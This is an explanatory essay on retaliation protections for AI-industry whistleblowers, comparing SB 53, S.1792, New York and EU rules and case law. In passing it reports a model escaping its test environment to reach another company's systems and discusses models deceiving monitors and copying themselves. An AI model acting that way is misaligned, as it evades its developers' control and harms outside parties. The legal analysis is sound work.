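# Protection against retaliation for people who report AI safety concerns in good faith

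## What a retaliation claim consists of, and which rules cover AI workers

An employer retaliates when it harms a worker for making a protected report. In the AI industry, the reporter is typically a researcher, engineer or safety specialist who believes that a model is dangerous or that the company has broken a rule, and tells a manager, regulator or legislator. The harm may be dismissal, loss of pay or shares, or something less formal, such as removal from a project. Whistleblower laws prohibit retaliation and let the worker seek compensation or reinstatement.

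A protected report is a disclosure whose subject, recipient and basis meet the conditions set by a law or company policy. The basis is what the worker believed and the grounds for believing it. Under most modern statutes, the belief need only have been reasonable when the worker made the report, even if an investigation later finds nothing wrong. Other rules depend on the worker's honesty or motive ("good faith"), and the strictest position would protect only reports that prove correct. Much of the argument in this field is about which of these standards to use. The standard matters only to workers whom some law covers, and it is often uncertain whether any law covers people at AI companies.

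### At-will employment and the elements of a claim

Employment in the United States is "at will" by default, which means that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract provides otherwise. (Montana is the only state with a statute that generally requires good cause.) Someone who loses a job after raising a safety concern therefore has no general right to a fair explanation and must base a claim on an exception, such as a retaliation statute, which makes one particular reason for dismissal unlawful. Most European countries expect the employer to justify a dismissal, so a worker there can challenge it even if the whistleblower law does not apply.

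A court or agency deciding a retaliation claim works through six questions:

1. Does the law cover this worker?
2. Does it cover what the worker reported?
3. Did the report go to a recipient the law recognises?
4. Did the worker hold the belief the law requires?
5. Did the employer do something serious enough to count, which lawyers call an adverse action?
6. Did the report cause it?

A claim normally fails if the answer to any of these questions is no. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give an example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, which argues for a federal statute. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it unclear whether existing law would have protected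 an engineer who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body.

California's general whistleblower statute covers only a company's employees, so it probably would not protect an engineer who worked on contract for an outside testing firm. An employee who warned that a model might escape would face a different problem, because that risk is not yet a violation of any law. Under most statutes, the state's Attorney General would be an acceptable recipient of the warning, while a journalist usually would not. The engineer would also have to show that the employer took an adverse action because of the report. Dismissal plainly counts as an adverse action. Exclusion from meetings is harder to establish as one, and the employer will usually have another explanation for either.

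Sayidali and colleagues describe a dispute over that last point. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that the dismissal was unrelated to what she had raised, and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish why the company dismissed her.

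### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

A dispute over a contract, rather than a dismissal, drew lawmakers' attention to AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in 2024. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Staff who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo's was worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He refused to sign. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI backed down, and he kept the equity. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press for this and think the law would have given him little help.

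The case fits the six questions badly because OpenAI's agreement attached a financial penalty to anything Kokotajlo might say later, rather than punishing him for a report he had already made. He was also leaving the company, so a rule against dismissing or demoting people would not have protected him. A law meant to address this kind of pressure must cover former workers and bar contracts in which workers give up that protection for money.

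In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relays a Washington Post report on their letter, they alleged that the agreements could have exposed workers to penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower compensation, in violation of federal law. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

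The SEC was a natural place to go because one of its rules forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to report possible securities violations to the Commission, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. But the rule covers only such reports, and a warning that a model is dangerous does not qualify unless the company has also misled its investors about the danger.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, had made the broader complaint a month earlier in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not illegal because nobody had yet regulated them. The law was therefore least likely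 to cover the warnings they thought most important. They asked the companies to fill the gap voluntarily by dropping agreements that bar criticism over risk, setting up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not retaliating against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* reports advocates' point that nuclear and airline safety workers have legal whistleblower protections specific to their industries, while AI workers have none. A legislature that accepts the signatories' argument can protect reports of danger whether or not the conduct is illegal, or it can make the dangerous conduct illegal so that ordinary whistleblower law applies. California has since done some of both.

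### The rules that now apply

The table lists the main rules as of the start of December 2026. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Employees in any industry, but not contractors | Violations of law | Government and law enforcement agencies; a superior; a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem; a public body holding an inquiry | In force |
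| California SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | The state Attorney General; a federal authority; a superior; a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | In force since January 2026 |
| New York Labor Law § 740 | Current and former employees; individual independent contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor; a public body, usually after an attempt to tell the employer | In force |
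| 41 U.S.C. § 4712 and 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Contract-related violations, waste and abuse; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Members and committees of Congress, among others | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let others acquire advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement and the Attorney General; Congress; a supervisor; a colleague with power to act | Bill, not enacted |
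| EU Whistleblower Directive, through Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others with a work connection; relatives and colleagues who could suffer for the report | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels; public authorities; the public, under conditions | Applies to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 directly protects reports of danger, but only from some employees and only about very large dangers, which it calls catastrophic risks. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological,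 radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large it is.

The law also protects employees indirectly, through the duties it places on companies. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaching any of these duties violates California law, so § 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the breach, whether or not that employee works on safety. LawAI points out that employees are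 legally protected for the first time when they contradict their company's published safety claims, provided they do so to a government authority.

That answers a fair part of the open letter's argument, at least for people with employment contracts under California law. A worker who in 2024 could only have reported that something was dangerous may now be able to report that it breaks the company's published framework. But a risk of 49 deaths is below the law's threshold, as LawAI notes, and a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents may be too. It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI expects the wording to cover most people whose work touches on safety, and possibly information-security staff, but thinks the courts may have to decide. The law also covers few companies. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only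 OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, though newer training runs have probably lengthened that list.

The exclusion of contractors seems to me the more serious gap for this industry.

The exclusion of contractors may be the more serious gap.

AI companies often hire outsiders for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). As outsiders, these workers may have no retaliation claim in California, but New York and the EU cover individual contractors.

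The engineer's protection in the Hugging Face example would depend on the rule. Section 1102.5 would help only if there were a legal violation to point to. SB 53 covers this type of risk, since it lists both escape from control and autonomous cyberattack, but the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger reached the catastrophic threshold. New York's law has no such threshold, and LawAI observes that it can cover significant harm to a single person. However, it is unclear whether an intrusion into another company's computers endangers "public health or safety".

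The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, would ease that doubt by adding national security to the list. Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting people who disclose a danger, but its definition refers to a failure "to appropriately respond" to one. That wording easily covers an engineer who had raised the problem and seen managers ignore it, but is a poorer fit for one who reports the danger on the day of discovering it.

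The bill addresses both difficulties in Kokotajlo's case. It covers former workers and the terms that apply after employment, and no contract can waive its rights, including one that sends disputes to private arbitration. A worker could complain to the Secretary of Labor, go to federal court if no decision came within 180 days, and get the job back with double back pay. But the bill would protect only reports to officials, Congress or people inside the company. It would not protect criticism in the press, and OpenAI's agreement forbade public criticism.

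Some AI workers may already have federal protection that is often overlooked in this debate. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) describes two statutes that protect employees of federal contractors who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. AI companies that sell to federal agencies are contractors. The statutes don't apply to elements of the intelligence community, and it is less clear how they treat dangers unrelated to the government work. An executive order of 20 November 2026 requires contractors to tell the White House about certain congressional requests. The order doesn't change the two statutes, but National Law Review warns that managers may not know how to respond when an employee has been in contact with Congress.

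In the EU, the report must concern a breach of the AI Act, so a danger alone is not enough. But the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so reporting that a provider neglected such a risk can count as reporting a breach. The Directive also protects some public disclosures, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public interest is imminent. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosures, even when danger is imminent.

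Illinois SB 315, a newer state law on frontier models, protects workers from retaliation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The think tank published this comparison before the bill became law. Like SB 53, SB 315 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights and to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's RAISE Act, another newer law on frontier models, appears to have no anti-retaliation rule of its own. The comparison names only the California and Illinois laws as counterparts when it discusses whistleblowers, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Either way, § 740 protects workers in New York, and its danger standard is broader than SB 53's.

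### The federal position in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced S.1792 in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labour, and 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports the attempt and lists the bill as still pending on 5 November.

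In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had also offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but S.1792 covered independent contractors from the start. The amendment will become law only if it is in the final text that Congress passes and the President signs. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent fight over that text in November, about exports of AI chips to China.

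The Great American AI Act covers many more subjects but offers whistleblowers less protection. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would ban retaliation against employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI laws. If that description is right, the draft would not protect employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law, which is the case the open letter was about.

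The draft would also block states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as raising the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws to national standards, and says general labour and workplace protections would be preserved. Section 1102.5 and § 740 should survive on that reading. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk is less secure because it is part of a law about frontier developers. The federal draft, as described, contains no equivalent protection.

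The sponsors have since divided the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July, and that Obernolte hoped for a combined floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the act to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

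Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee. Democrats will control both chambers, so the committees that would take up S.1792 and the FRONTIER Act will have new chairs. Unless Grassley's amendment becomes law first as part of the defence bill, AI workers will begin 2027 without a federal whistleblower statute specific to them.

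## The case for protecting any reasonable belief

All the rules in the table above protect some reports that turn out to be wrong, because workers often have to report a danger before anyone has investigated it. Someone who thinks a test is unsafe has to speak before it starts, knowing only what they have learned on the job. They usually can't search another team's records or question its managers, as a later investigator can. If protection depended on the investigator's findings, workers would have to risk losing their job before an inquiry had even begun. Supporters of the reasonable-belief standard conclude that the law should judge whether the belief was reasonable when the worker made the report.

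Supporters of a reasonable-belief standard can also argue that a useful warning is often hard to confirm afterwards, because the company can quietly repair the fault, cancel the test, or decline to investigate. A rule that protected only confirmed reports would therefore give the employer some control over whether the worker was protected.

Protecting any reasonable belief still excludes baseless suspicions, which aren't reasonable, and lies, which the person reporting doesn't believe. Recital 32 of the EU Whistleblower Directive describes the standard as a safeguard against malicious, frivolous and abusive reports. Under the same recital, people who report inaccurate information by honest mistake keep their protection, whatever their motive for reporting.

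### Actual belief and objective reasonableness

American tribunals apply the standard in two steps, which *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011) explains in detail. The Administrative Review Board, which decides whistleblower appeals for the US Department of Labor, decided the case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud that protects employees of publicly traded companies.

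Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer, who worked at the Baltimore unit of Parexel, a company that tests drugs for manufacturers, said that colleagues were falsifying data. According to their complaints, Neuschafer, a research nurse, noticed in March 2006 that four subjects' charts lacked the times of their cognitive tests. A colleague filled in the current time, although the tests had taken place earlier, and the study's coordinator told Neuschafer that it was "no big deal". Sylvester, a manager responsible for accurate data, reported the same entries and later reported false times for blood samples. Parexel dismissed Sylvester in June for not being "a team player" and Neuschafer in August, saying that her personality did not fit in.

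A Labor Department judge rejected both claims without a hearing. He thought the women had to describe an actual violation of the fraud laws, and that their allegations were speculative until an agency took enforcement action. The Board disagreed and sent the case back. At that stage it had to assume the complaints were accurate, so it never decided whether anyone at Parexel had falsified anything.

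Under the Board's test, the worker must first have actually believed that the conduct broke one of the laws the statute lists. The worker's education and sophistication are relevant to that question. The tribunal then asks whether the belief was objectively reasonable, given the knowledge available to someone in the same circumstances with the same training and experience. It examines the grounds the worker had, whether or not the report mentioned them. An engineer who sends a manager a two-line warning can therefore explain the test results behind it later.

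A belief that passes both steps earns protection even if mistaken. It may also concern a violation that has not happened yet, as long as the worker has facts that make it seem likely. The Administrative Review Board wrote that an employee "need not wait until a law has actually been broken" to raise a concern safely.

The reference to training can help or hurt an AI worker. A contractor who labels data can reasonably rely on what managers say about a model. A researcher who designed the evaluation may see a danger that others would miss, but a tribunal will also expect that researcher to know the innocent explanations, such as that the test was built to tempt the model into misbehaving. Specialists disagree widely about how dangerous current models are. That disagreement should not defeat a claim, because the test is whether a reasonable person with that background could hold the belief,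 even if most of the field disagrees. The Board approved the view that a tribunal must hear the evidence when reasonable minds could differ, so the worker would get a hearing but could still lose.

Lawyers for employers saw *Sylvester* as a large change. The law firm McGuireWoods wrote that the decision upset accepted standards, including a requirement that a complaint relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed laws. But the firm acknowledged that courts had regularly held that a worker need not show an actual violation. So the law already protected reasonable mistakes, and *Sylvester* changed how closely a complaint had to match the statute. That matters in AI companies, where people tend to describe problems in technical terms and leave the legal classification to someone else.

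*Sylvester* would probably be the leading precedent if Congress passed S.1792. The Senate bill uses the same phrase as Sarbanes-Oxley, "reasonably believes constitutes", and the same procedure for complaints to the Secretary of Labor. Federal courts could still read the words differently, because the Board's decisions don't bind them.

English law reached a similar test when the Court of Appeal decided *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Students told Babula, an American lecturer, that his predecessor had separated Muslim students from the rest of a business class, taught them religion, and wished for an attack on London like that of 11 September 2001. Babula suspected incitement to racial hatred and feared an attack. He contacted the CIA and the FBI, told the college that he had done so, and went to the London police on the agencies' advice. He later claimed that the college had dismissed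 him for making these reports.

In *Babula v Waltham Forest College*, the employment tribunal threw out the claim because it thought the alleged conduct could at worst have stirred up religious hatred, and only incitement to racial hatred was then an offence. An earlier decision, *Kraus v Penna*, had held that a worker could be reasonably mistaken about facts but not about whether a legal duty existed. The Court of Appeal rejected that distinction and revived the claim. Lord Justice Wall explained that the belief is the particular worker's own, that its reasonableness is judged objectively, and that a reasonable belief can be wrong. New Law Journal's *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) therefore lists actual belief and reasonableness as separate findings for a tribunal to make.

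Guy Dehn, director of the whistleblowing charity Public Concern at Work, made the practical argument for this result. He told the Law Gazette that *Kraus*, taken seriously, meant employees had to seek legal advice before they reported anything. This difficulty would be worse in AI, where some of the statutes are less than a year old and no court has interpreted them.

Whether a report is true still matters as evidence of whether the belief was reasonable. The Court of Appeal quoted an earlier tribunal's observation that a worker who claims to have seen something personally will struggle to show a reasonable belief if it never happened. An engineer who wrongly concludes from a colleague's summary that a model tried to copy itself may have made a reasonable mistake, but one who claims to have watched it happen in the logs would find that much harder to show.

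AI workers face a harder problem when the harm they want to report is improbable. In *Kraus*, the worker had warned that a company might breach employment legislation, and the tribunal held that "might" was not enough because the statute covered breaches that were "likely", meaning more probable than not. The Court of Appeal rejected the tribunal's reasoning about mistakes of law but thought the outcome correct on the facts. *Sylvester* also refers to a violation that is likely to happen, and the EU Directive to one that is "very likely to occur". Safety researchers often want to report an outcome that has perhaps a 5% chance of happening but would be terrible if it did. Laws that protect only reports of breaches handle such warnings badly. Protecting reports of danger can work better, because a danger can be serious without being probable.

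Article 6 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* requires a person to have had reasonable grounds to believe, when reporting, that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. It therefore expressly covers reasonable mistakes about the law, a result the English courts had to reach through interpretation. The definition of reportable information includes "reasonable suspicions". Recital 43 does not require positive evidence, but it excludes unsubstantiated rumour and information that is already fully public.

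Article 6 differs slightly from the American test because it could protect someone who has reasonable grounds for a belief but doesn't actually hold it. The same is true of California's "reasonable cause to believe" standard. The difference probably has little effect in Europe, since recital 32 excludes anyone who deliberately reports false information.

### When a sincere belief is not enough

Some honest people fail the objective step. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), Breeden, a school district employee, met with her male supervisor and another man to review reports on job applicants. One report quoted a sexually explicit comment an applicant had made to a colleague. The supervisor read it aloud, turned to Breeden and said he didn't know what it meant. The other man said he would explain later, and both men chuckled. Breeden complained to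 the supervisor and other officials.

She said the supervisor then treated her harshly and that a month later she had a job with much less authority, according to Fox News' *High court unanimously rejects sex harassment case*. She sued in 1997. She said that ten days later the district moved her to largely clerical work in a trailer several miles from the main office.

Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, prohibits sexual harassment only if it is severe or pervasive. An appeals court accepted that the remark did not meet this standard but thought that Breeden could reasonably have believed it was illegal. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that no reasonable person could have believed that. The justices did not decide whether Title VII protects reasonable mistakes, because Breeden would have lost even if it did. Her original complaint was therefore unprotected,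 whatever the supervisor's reasons for how he treated her.

FindLaw's *High Court Raises Bar for Employee Retaliation Claims* tells employers that courts should compare the allegation with the legal standard, and that a claim that falls short fails even if the employee is sincere. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who defends reasonable belief as a standard that ordinary workers can follow. Federal appeals judges had found Breeden's belief reasonable, but four years after she sued, the Supreme Court said that no reasonable person could share it.

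Babula and Breeden both misjudged the law, but Breeden's error was larger. Babula confused two closely related kinds of incitement, only one of which was then a crime, while Breeden treated a single remark as harassment under a statute that requires much more. *Breeden* is likely to influence whistleblower cases too, since the Board in *Sylvester* cited an appeals court's view that the objective tests under Sarbanes-Oxley and Title VII are similar.

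An AI worker could make a small or a large error under SB 53. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including some cases in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls. According to LawAI, the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose an employee sees a model deceive its monitors during such an evaluation and complains that the company has not told the state. The employee would be mistaken, because the company did not have to report the deception. An engineer from another team might reasonably make that mistake, but the person who designed the evaluation would find it much harder to show that the mistake was reasonable.

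### What the worker has to believe

A lenient test of belief is of limited use if the statute sets a very high bar for what the worker must believe. The rules that matter most for AI workers describe the belief in similar words but differ considerably in what it must be about.

| Rule | Belief required | What the belief must be about | Minimum harm or likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | "Reasonable cause to believe" | A violation of law | No minimum harm |
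| SB 53, in Labor Code § 1107.1(a) | "Reasonable cause to believe" | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | For a danger: a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| S.1792 | "Reasonably believes" | A violation of federal law involving AI; a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger"; a security lapse | No figure |
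| EU Directive, Article 6 | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Information about a breach of the EU law it covers | The breach has occurred or is very likely to occur |

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" in S.1792 comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be, and excluded harm that could arise only in speculative or improbable conditions. So an AI worker needs a plausible account of how the harm would come about, but doesn't need to expect a particular number of deaths. S.1792 is slightly broader than the older law because it refers to a danger that AI "may pose".

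Supporters of the bill have criticized the other phrase, "failure to appropriately respond". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that it creates a "double evidentiary burden" that no comparable statute imposes. The worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. They add that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts might take years to settle the meaning. Until then, an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the worker had no protection. They recommend deleting the phrase.

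Gitau and colleagues describe a heavier burden on workers than the bill's text imposes. The bill protects a worker who provides information about "any conduct that the covered individual reasonably believes constitutes" an AI violation, and it defines an AI violation to include the failure to respond. The reasonable-belief test therefore applies to both the danger and the response, and a worker who was reasonably mistaken about either could still be protected. Gitau and colleagues also credit the bill with holding employees to a reasonable-belief standard, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to prove that the company responded badly.

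Protecting any reasonable belief also weakens a company's defence that it had already fixed the fault. If the company fixed it quietly before the worker went to a regulator, the fix would matter only to the extent that the worker knew or should have known about it. A cosmetic fix would matter even less if someone with the worker's training could see that it was cosmetic.

But the phrase does require a second belief, and workers may have poor grounds for it. An engineer can often judge whether a test environment is secure, but may not know whether the company is responding properly, because that can depend on discussions among executives and lawyers that the engineer never sees. The problem is worst for the first report to a manager, since the company normally has no chance to respond until that report is made. *Sylvester* partly addresses this by protecting reports of violations that are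 about to occur. A worker who knew that the test would start the next morning with no changes could reasonably believe that the company was about to fail to respond. A worker who reported the danger weeks ahead would have difficulty claiming this. Deleting the phrase would be safer, even though the burden is lighter than Gitau and colleagues claim.

The bill's wording also favours workers by protecting information about an actual AI violation as well as information about conduct that the worker reasonably believes to be one. Read literally, it would protect a correct report even if the worker had weak grounds for it. SB 53 and the EU Directive have no such alternative, so neither would protect a worker who merely guessed correctly.

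SB 53 does not require a failure to respond, but it sets a much higher threshold of harm. Under § 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk rather than only a good-faith concern. She contrasts this with the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law that sets no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation.

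As with S.1792, the worker doesn't have to prove the danger. The 50-person and $1 billion figures are part of what the employee must have reasonable cause to believe, so an employee whose estimate turns out to be far too high can still be protected. Luskin's objection still largely holds, though, because reasonable cause requires some basis for an estimate. A security engineer may have excellent evidence that a model can escape but almost none about how many people it would hurt afterwards. LawAI makes a related argument that AI risks are too new and uncertain for anyone to calculate this kind of harm with confidence, and worries that employees will keep quiet as a result.

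SB 53 suits low-probability warnings better than the laws on breaches do. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, but the catastrophe need not be likely. An employee who saw a 5% chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack could have a good claim, but one who was certain of a $100 million attack would have none under the danger provision.

That employee might still be able to report a violation of law, because section 1102.5 has no minimum harm requirement and § 1107.1 expressly leaves it intact. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* proposed that S.1792 should cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni as an example. SB 53's rule on published frameworks already does part of this for large developers, but it doesn't make every internal protocol a legal duty.

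### A warning before the escape

Suppose that in June 2026 an engineer who ran safety evaluations at OpenAI in California warned her manager that a model could break out of its test environment and reach other organisations' systems. Suppose she believed this because the model had found unknown flaws in earlier tests and the environment was not completely cut off from the internet. The next month a model did break out and reached Hugging Face. She could not have named the flaw it would use, because nobody knew of it.

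She actually held the belief, and a security specialist with those two facts could reasonably hold it too. The escape would help as evidence in a later dispute, but she shouldn't need it. If OpenAI had repaired the environment in time, her belief in June would have been just as reasonable. Whether each law protected her depends on what it required her belief to be about.

**California Labor Code § 1102.5 would protect her only if she also had reasonable cause to believe that her information disclosed a violation of law.** The possibility of an escape is not itself a violation. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime, but the usual offences require intent, and she thought OpenAI was only being careless. Her case would be much stronger if the company's published framework promised particular containment measures and she had reason to think the test lacked them, because she would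 then be warning of a violation of SB 53 that was already under way. She would still be protected if she made a reasonable mistake about what the framework required.

**SB 53's danger provision would protect her if she had grounds to expect harm on a catastrophic scale.** Her job makes her a covered employee on almost any reading, and a model that evades its developer's control is one of the listed kinds of risk. The size of the harm would be harder to establish. To show that a single cyberattack can pass the $1 billion mark, she could cite NotPetya, malware that spread across the world in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage by a widely cited US government estimate. She would also need to show that this model posed a comparable risk, for example through test results showing that it could spread between networks. It is also uncertain how much of the loss from a cyberattack counts as property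 damage. A warning that the model might get into one outside company and read some files would not be enough.

The escape confirms that the model could get out, but it does little to show that she had reason in June to expect deaths or a billion dollars in damage. LawAI also notes that SB 53 doesn't protect warnings about the risk of a critical safety incident as such. Loss of control counts as such an incident only when it causes death or bodily injury.

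**The federal contractor statutes may offer her the simplest route.** They protect disclosures of information that an employee reasonably believes is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They don't require a failure to respond or a minimum number of victims. She can give the warning to someone at the contractor who is responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct, so she should check that her manager has that role. She would still have to explain how a computer intrusion endangers the public, and it remains unclear whether the statutes cover dangers unrelated to the company's government work.

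**The EU Directive would probably not have protected the same warning from a colleague in Europe.** eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that, according to the European Commission, protection would not automatically apply to reports of AI Act infringements until 2 August 2026. Before then, people with a professional connection to a model provider could report anonymously through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, but they had to rely on secrecy for protection. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argued in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that existing product safety rules might already cover some AI concerns. The Directive also covers the security of network and information systems, but the colleague would need to identify a breach of one of the EU laws listed in its annex.

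The colleague could also rely on Article 6, which protects someone who had reasonable grounds to believe that the information fell within the Directive's scope. A reasonable mistake about the starting date might therefore be enough, but the Commission's public statement makes that mistake hard to defend. The colleague would have a better claim from 2 August if the warning concerned a breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to assess and mitigate a systemic risk.

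**English law would protect a colleague in London poorly.** It covers information that tends to show that the health or safety of even one person is likely to be endangered. But an escape that the colleague thought possible rather than probable would not count as "likely" under *Kraus*, and a break-in at a software company may not physically endanger anyone.

**S.1792 would protect the California engineer most clearly if she had already raised the problem and OpenAI was going ahead without changes.** She could then reasonably believe that the company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. If the June warning was her first, she would have to argue that such a failure was about to occur.

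She might avoid that argument by reporting a security vulnerability instead. The bill separately protects reports of a lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. This provision doesn't require a danger to the public or a failure to respond. A warning only that the model could escape might not qualify, because a model could escape without anyone acquiring it. But if she reasonably believed that the weakness could also let someone outside the company obtain the model's weights, the bill would protect her from the day she first reported it.

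## The case for requiring good faith

The engineer in the last example had specific grounds for her warning that a model might escape. An equally worried colleague with only a hunch would not be protected under nearly all of those laws. Some rules instead require the person to have reported in good faith. That phrase has two meanings, one of which protects more people than reasonable belief does and the other fewer.

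Good faith can mean that the worker honestly believed what the report said. This standard is easier to meet than the two-step reasonable-belief test, because the belief doesn't also have to be one that a reasonable person could share. Good faith can also mean that the worker had a proper motive and reported mainly to get the problem fixed, rather than to hurt a manager or gain something. This standard is harder to meet, because a worker with a true report and excellent evidence can still fail it.

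### Good faith as honesty

Workers know what they believe, but they can only guess whether a court will find the belief reasonable. Under an honesty rule, Breeden, whose belief the Supreme Court found unreasonable, would only have had to show that she was sincere. The same rule would help an AI engineer who fears a catastrophe but can't estimate whether the harm would reach SB 53's threshold, because the engineer could report the concern without consulting a lawyer or modeling the damage.

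An honesty rule also brings in weak evidence that may matter in combination. One tester may feel uneasy about a model's answers, and another may have noticed a gap in a log. Perhaps neither has reasonable grounds for alarm, but someone who received both reports might.

The main drawback of protecting every sincere report is that workers have less reason to check their facts. Someone who could have settled the question by opening a file would get the same protection as someone who spent a week investigating, and the colleagues they accused would bear the consequences. The company would also struggle to discipline a person who kept making sincere but baseless allegations.

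The gain in certainty is also smaller than it looks, because a tribunal cannot observe a belief and has to infer it from the evidence. A worker with very weak grounds will find it hard to prove sincerity, and the employer may search the worker's messages for signs of doubt.

A mistaken report does the least harm when it stays inside the company, which can check it without publicity. That is a reason to protect workers who make any honest report internally, and to require reasonable grounds only when they report outside the company. SB 53 partly follows this approach, but it leaves some honest reporters unprotected.

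### The mismatch inside SB 53

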